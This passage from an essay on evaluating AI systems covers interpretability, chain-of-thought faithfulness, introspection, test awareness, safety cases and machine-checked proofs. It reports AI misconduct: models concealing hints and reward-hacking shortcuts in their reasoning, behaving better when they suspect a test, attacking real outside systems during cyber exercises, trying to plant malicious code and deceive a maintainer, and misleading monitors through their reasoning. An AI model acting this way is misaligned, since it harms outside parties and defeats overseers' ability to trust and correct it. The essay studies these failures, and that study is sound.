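*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is the most direct check for rival explanations. It tests all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 questions across three models. For 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common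 could each change the preference.

Such rivals appeared for 13 of the 15 less confident answers but only 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, it may be easier to settle on one explanation for a model's more confident answers.

### Choosing between explanations

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they don't give up on finding the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests choosing between explanations of networks the way scientists choose between theories. It responds to a case in which two research groups published inconsistent explanations of how a model does the same task, both apparently valid.

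They list "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important for choosing between rivals are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts new data that nobody used to create it. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it only make it worse, which they measure by

log(accuracy) − complexity.

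Suppose an explanation makes a wrong prediction and someone adds an exception to cover it. If the exception raises the first term by 2 and the complexity by 5, the new explanation is worse by 3.

These are sensible ways to reject bad explanations, but they don't always leave only one. Simplicity can't settle the choice between units A and B, or single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' small networks. It is also unclear why a trained network should have the simplest mechanism that fits. Fruitfulness is a better guide because it requires the explanation to pass a new test.

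Adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged, because an explanation that has already failed stays failed. More varied interventions can also provide new tests. Yavuz found 12 neurons that a small model relied on when answering questions about capital cities, but whose activations were nearly the same whatever the question was. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That test alone couldn't show whether the neurons held information about the right city. A second test suggested they didn't, since replacing their activations with those from questions about *other* cities changed almost nothing.

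It is hard to know which intervention to try. In the network with units A and B, we could see the two pathways and force each in turn. In a large model, a second pathway may become active only on certain inputs, and researchers might not think to look for it. A perfect score on interchange interventions doesn't prove that an explanation is true of the model either, as the 159 matches in the XOR network show.

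Some philosophers and researchers would accept several explanations of the same model. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could likewise be judged by whether they help people predict and control a model. This is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything the user needs, but less reassuring when they make different predictions about an untested situation.

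*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one. A person could then believe whatever the explanations have in common. If every circuit that reproduced the pneumonia network's scores relied on the metal token, the doctor could conclude that the network used the token, even if nobody knew which circuit was the real one. But nobody can list all the circuits in a network of that size.

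## Is a model's own account of its reasoning evidence?

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, even though nobody can list all of its circuits. No earlier opaque system could reply in words. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can be convincing whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can help cause the answer, because the model uses it as input when producing the rest of the text. A model can also explain an answer afterwards, and although that explanation can't have caused the answer, it may still report the cause correctly. Some accounts neither help cause the answer nor correctly report what did.

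Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning causes its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could reach the correct answer despite such changes. In those cases the model probably didn't need the written steps, though they might still have described a calculation it carried out internally.

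### Testing the reasoning with hints

The usual test of whether reasoning reports the cause of an answer starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question. Researchers record the model's answer, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is

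answers that followed the hint and disclosed it / all answers that followed the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answers to the example questions in a prompt followed a pattern, such as always being in the same position. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that, unlike the earlier ones, had been trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so apparent thoroughness was not a sign that the reasoning was faithful.

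Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these disclosure rates:

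| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

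The professor's hint had either the highest disclosure rate or nearly the lowest, depending on the method. One likely reason is that a model's reasoning can mention the professor but support the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but Claude had to judge whether the argument depended on the hint. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, was almost twice what Chen's team found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A model's faithfulness rate is therefore of little use without the hints and the judge that produced it. Some answers may also have switched for other reasons, since almost any added text can change what a model writes.

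People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Helpful hints may be the hardest to detect from a model's stated reasoning. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When the hint was helpful, someone reading the model's reasoning would usually have thought it had solved the puzzle unaided.

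Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, even in models trained to reason at length, although these were generally more faithful than others.

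### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers train models partly by rewarding solutions that pass automatic checks, and a model can pass by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that works only on the test cases. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that during a training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a discussion thread, quotes the details from the accompanying safety report.

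Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

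This run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first.

The same innocent-looking reasoning was therefore weaker evidence at the end of the run than at the start. Suppose one solution in ten uses a shortcut, and the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If 11.2% of shortcuts are silent, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut has a 1.2% chance of containing one:

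(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) = 0.012.

If 36.4% are silent, the chance is 3.9%. A reader could not tell from the reasoning which figure applies. They would have to know how the developers trained the model, and outsiders rarely do.

Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep that reasoning faithful. Chen's team found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A model's design may also matter. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a blog post, relays a news report that OpenAI has adopted "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a network do more calculation before it writes each word. This could make written reasoning less faithful, though the post says nobody has reported such a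 problem with OpenAI's model Astra.

### The case for reading it anyway

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is valuable because models often need it. A standard language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in one pass. To solve a problem that takes more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A person or another model monitoring it can read them too. If a model has to plan a complicated sabotage in writing, a monitor will probably be able to find the plan.

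This argument is weaker for easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. The text could also carry information in a form people don't recognise. Young cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning in text that seems to be about something else.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that written reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful. For most practical purposes, it only needs to help a monitor predict particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm. This seems right for catching misbehaviour. If a model writes "I'll make the tests pass without fixing the bug", its developers have good reason to check the code, even when the rest of the reasoning is inaccurate. But a page of reasoning with no such sentence is much weaker evidence that the code is sound, and the Google run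 shows how training can weaken that evidence further.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do. They object that hint tests become less informative as models get better at resisting hints. Instead, they asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If a is the share of correct predictions without explanations and b the share with them, the score is

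(b − a) / (1 − a).

For example, explanations that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would score about 33%, because they added 10 of the 30 points available. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did contain information about how the models decided.

Much of this information didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell only slightly. The average for the Claude models they tested went from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the largest drop for any family of models was 4.3 points. The drop was consistent, which suggests some self-knowledge, but another model's guess at a good reason for the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

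About 6% to 15% of a model's explanations also led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their results aren't limited to explanations given afterwards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines after-the-fact explanations from six leading models, which tried to identify a teenager's writing and then had to explain their mistakes. In 603 sessions, they attributed their mistakes to the text or the set-up only four times. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, yet it was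 the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the texts without knowing the answer. A self-critical tone was therefore no sign of good judgement here. The study concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement, although it didn't test whether they named the real causes of the errors.

### Can a model observe its own states?

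An accurate report could still be a lucky guess, or repeat something the model learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore requires that the report would have changed if the internal state had, and that the model did not infer the state from its own earlier words. The model must also register the state as a state of its own, so being inclined to say "love" and then saying it is not enough.

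To test this, Lindsey took the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a Claude model and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

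Failures were more common than successes, and some were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the details models add, such as how an injected thought feels, may be made up.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models might detect only that something was unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal activity unchanged but used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two models with public weights, could often detect injections, much as Claude had. But they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer.

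Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models because those models aren't publicly available in the form it requires. They also don't conclude that models lack introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on public models with further controls. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained. According to Singh and colleagues, the models in that study could detect that something had happened but not identify what it was. Barez and colleagues describe another negative result, in which models judged the level of randomness set for their own word choices no more accurately than they judged it for other models.

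Even the favourable results concern models noticing a concept that researchers planted. To report why it classified an X-ray as showing pneumonia, a model would have to track many influences and their relative importance. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use even for calculations.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People are not always good at explaining their own reasoning either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may not know that something influenced them, or even that their response had changed. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

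Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour mostly by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an observer might. People's reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Mayne and colleagues' result looks similar, since another model's explanation was almost as useful as the model's own. The hint experiments fit less well, because a professor's opinion is a noticeable and plausible reason for an answer, yet Claude judged that the models disclosed it only about half the time.

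Psychologists and philosophers still dispute what the human studies show. Critics objected early on that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one related study found evidence that people have some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

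People can still check a language model's reasons against the evidence, just as they can check a person's. A model is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run it again from exactly the same starting point and change only the cause given in its explanation. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice.

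## Do good test results carry over to new conditions?

Rerunning a model from the same starting point shows what it does from that point. Users will start it from millions of other points that nobody has tried. The usual evidence that it will behave acceptably from those points is a long run of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution of

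(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. That limit still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, so they can seldom rule out rare but serious errors this way.

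The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers run each of 100 scenarios 30 times, and the model tends to fail either all 30 runs of a scenario or none. The 3,000 tests then provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

Most importantly, the tests have to resemble the uses. Suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind nobody tested. The clean record is no evidence about those, so in the worst case they all fail, and the overall failure rate could be as high as

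0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011,

or about 11,000 failures in a million uses. More tests of the old kind would hardly help, because 10,000 of those failures come from the untested 1%.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it is later used on. One occurred when the pneumonia network was applied to cases from Indiana. A better-known example involves a sepsis-prediction model sold by Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model, and Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that its AUC was 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and about one in eight of those alarms was correct. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases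 of sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before relying on it. Tuning the threshold can trade false alarms against missed cases, but it can't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but that would also be a failure to carry over, since a hospital needs the model to work for its own patients, whatever definition the developer used.

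### Models that recognise tests

The sepsis model gives a patient's record the same score whether a researcher or a nurse enters it, but a language model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, may behave better in a test than in use. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real uses, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while the rate in use will be 4.5%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the higher rate in use.

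The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how often this suspicion arises. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the models attacked anyone else. Mythos and Opus are Claude models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

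| Model | Runs in which it tried to carry out an attack on an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
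| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 attacked no outsiders here, but mostly because obstacles stopped it. A more capable model might have got past them, and OpenAI's two later models did attack outsiders.

Opus 5.5's record looks better, since it usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong. But it might also have suspected that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and they also attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether Anthropic's newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

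These measurements of suspicion are rough. A model can suspect a test without writing that it does. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test, but the question may have prompted the idea.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so a test could also exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, which they were. It might have attacked less often on the real internet, but its instructions didn't permit the attacks in the simulation either. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing is real, partly because some models also write this during real use.

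### Models that took reality for a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. In July the company had said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regretted basing that explanation only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

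The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way after only about one in every 100 actions. The model could identify the signs of a real system, but it rarely did so during its task.

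The investigators then replayed the incident with changes. At one point, they strengthened the evidence that the target was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When told outright that the system was real, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

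A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps in between. Testers who checked obedience right after giving an instruction would have measured it accurately for that moment but badly overestimated it for a task lasting many hours.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it thinks such recklessness is unlikely in ordinary use. Its audits before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

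The audits also missed a likely problem with the model's training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

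Estimates of how often such failures happen differ by a factor of thousands, which is another example of the generality problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. When the company built simulated exercises that reproduced the conditions behind those incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Neither number gives the failure rate for an ordinary user, because the transcripts came from several models and the simulations were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

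### Saying one thing and doing another

A separate incident happened during AISI's own tests in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

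Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that case in a simulation. They stopped the replay just before the attack and condensed the earlier work into a summary, as developers routinely do when a task becomes too long for a model to read back in full. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Starting from the same summary, they either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the attack.

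After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run when allowed to continue. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they had said that doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between words and actions in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. The models that continued also saw simulated responses to their actions, which could have made them more suspicious than the copies that only answered a question. That might explain some of the gap, but it doesn't make the answers better predictions of behaviour.

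Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. This explanation fits Lindsey's observation that alignment training often generalises poorly. Whether or not this explanation is right, a developer can't establish how a model will act by asking it hard ethical questions and marking the answers.

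### Safety cases and what defeats them

If no single test is enough, developers can try to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases for its models. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviews make sense at these points because each move exposes the model to new conditions.

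Anthropic had already published an argument of this kind in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides a similar argument into eight claims. One is that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. Support for the misalignment claim includes experience with earlier models, details of the training and the results of alignment tests. Further claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned.

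METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

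The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions during the company's checks. Examples left out of the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The philosopher John Pollock described two ways new information can defeat a justified belief. Suppose you believe a vase is red because it looks red. If its maker tells you it is white, you have evidence that your belief is false. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, the vase may still be red, but how it looks is no longer a good reason to think so.

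Safety cases can fail in both ways. A model attacking real organisations is direct evidence against the claim that it is safe to run in those conditions. Evidence that a model recognises tests works like the red lamp, because the model may be safe but its good results are no longer much reason to think so. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

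An argument from limited capability is less vulnerable to this problem, although a model could hide its abilities during tests. The argument's main weakness is that it stops holding once models become capable enough. METR's reason for thinking the risk was low in July wouldn't apply to a much more capable model, even if that model passed every alignment test its predecessor did.

Safety cases also often assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model tries something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one such attempt in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous attempt gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But the same cause can produce both failures. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When the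 monitor wasn't shown the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. If whatever misleads the model always misleads the monitor too, a dangerous attempt gets through once in 1,000 tasks, as often as it would without the monitor.

People can also write a safety case for a conclusion they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. Outside reviewers might catch this mistake, but they need an agreed way to judge the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well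 on the developer's tests. Until that changes, an auditor can check that a company followed its procedure, but not whether its conclusion is true.

### Whether mechanisms carry over better

Knowledge of what a system's behaviour depends on can support predictions that a record of success can't. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of Anthropic's incidents, had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When the investigators replayed the incident with added evidence that the company was real, the model continued interacting with the company's systems in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without that evidence. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only involved reading. A forceful instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

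This is the kind of causal knowledge Woodward describes, and it suggests making the limits of the task explicit in cases nobody has tested. The investigators got it without looking at the model's internals. But they couldn't safely apply it to Mythos 5, which sometimes ignored such limits a few steps after reading them. So even a good causal account of one model may fail for another from the same company.

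Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to predict what a chemical will do to people. They can justify the prediction by showing that the mechanism is the same in both. But if they already knew enough about the mechanism in people to show this, they would have little need for the animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. He argues that biologists can escape it by comparing only the stages of the mechanism at which the species are likely to differ.

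A neural network is an easier case in one respect, because a company can use exactly the same weights in testing and in the world, so that only the inputs change. But the inputs help determine which parts of the network matter. Li and Subramani found that the important neurons varied greatly even between examples of one task, so a mechanism traced in a short exercise may not be the one the network uses 20 hours into a real task. Researchers could look for the stages most likely to differ, as Steel recommends, but nobody has a reliable list of the stages in a large network.

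The interpretability evidence from the 2026 incidents was modest. Anthropic used one tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences and a simpler one that scores single words. The results "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state. The translations can include fabricated details, and the investigators said they placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions because researchers have more experience interpreting those. However, the same assessment had shown how misleading the written reasoning could be.

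Internal evidence still has an advantage over tests before release, because developers can collect it while people are using the model. If they knew which activations accompany a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they could check whether that suspicion was as strong in use as it had been in the laboratory. They would then be measuring one of the new conditions instead of guessing at it. But they would have to learn what those activations mean from situations they staged, and the same pattern might mean something else in a situation they hadn't thought of.

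## Can checking outputs replace knowing the system?

Someone who can check an AI system's answer can judge it without knowing how the system works, how reliable it is or how it will behave under new conditions. If the system factors 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right, even if the system gets most of its other answers wrong.

### A proof that a computer can check

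In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of a much harder result, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows any fixed power of the table's size.

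Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of formal proof, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's formal version has 440,000 lines, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Both formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. So although no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when it came out, there was already an excellent reason to believe the theorem.

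Lean treats a statement as a type, much as other languages treat "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. With a colon meaning "is a proof of", one of Lean's rules is:

if f : P → Q and p : P, then f(p) : Q.

If someone supplies a proof of R where f requires a proof of P, Lean rejects the step. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, applies such rules to every proof. Everything else, including the AI, only proposes proofs. A fault elsewhere can prevent someone from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. So believing the theorem doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel would apply the same rules even if the AI were trying to deceive everyone.

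### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel is a program, so it could contain a bug. This risk is low because the kernel is small enough for experts to study, and independently written programs can recheck the same proofs.

Lean accepts axioms without proof. It has a few standard ones that most mathematicians accept, but anyone can add others, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them. P versus NP, the more famous problem on which Valiant modelled his, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is presented as a machine-verified proof that the answer is no, but it adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite answer in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. They can't both be right, and the problem is still open. A Lean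 command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so finding the extra ones takes seconds, but somebody still has to judge whether they are true.

The formal statement must also match the intended claim. In VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the formal definition had allowed each result to be used only once, the kernel would have checked the proof just as strictly, but the theorem would have been weaker. Something like this may have happened in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic had used AI models to compare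 its formal proof with the printed one, so readers had to trust the AI on that point or make the comparison themselves.

To know what Lean has proved, a mathematician needs to understand only the final statement and the definitions behind it, and can ignore most of the proof's 73,000 lines.

But someone who does only this will know that the theorem is true without understanding why. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still allows authors to use AI but now requires a video of an author explaining each submission. A video is much weaker evidence than a Lean proof that a result is correct, but it is some evidence that a person understands the result, unless the author has memorised a script. The author has to explain the mathematics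 but needn't know how the AI found it.

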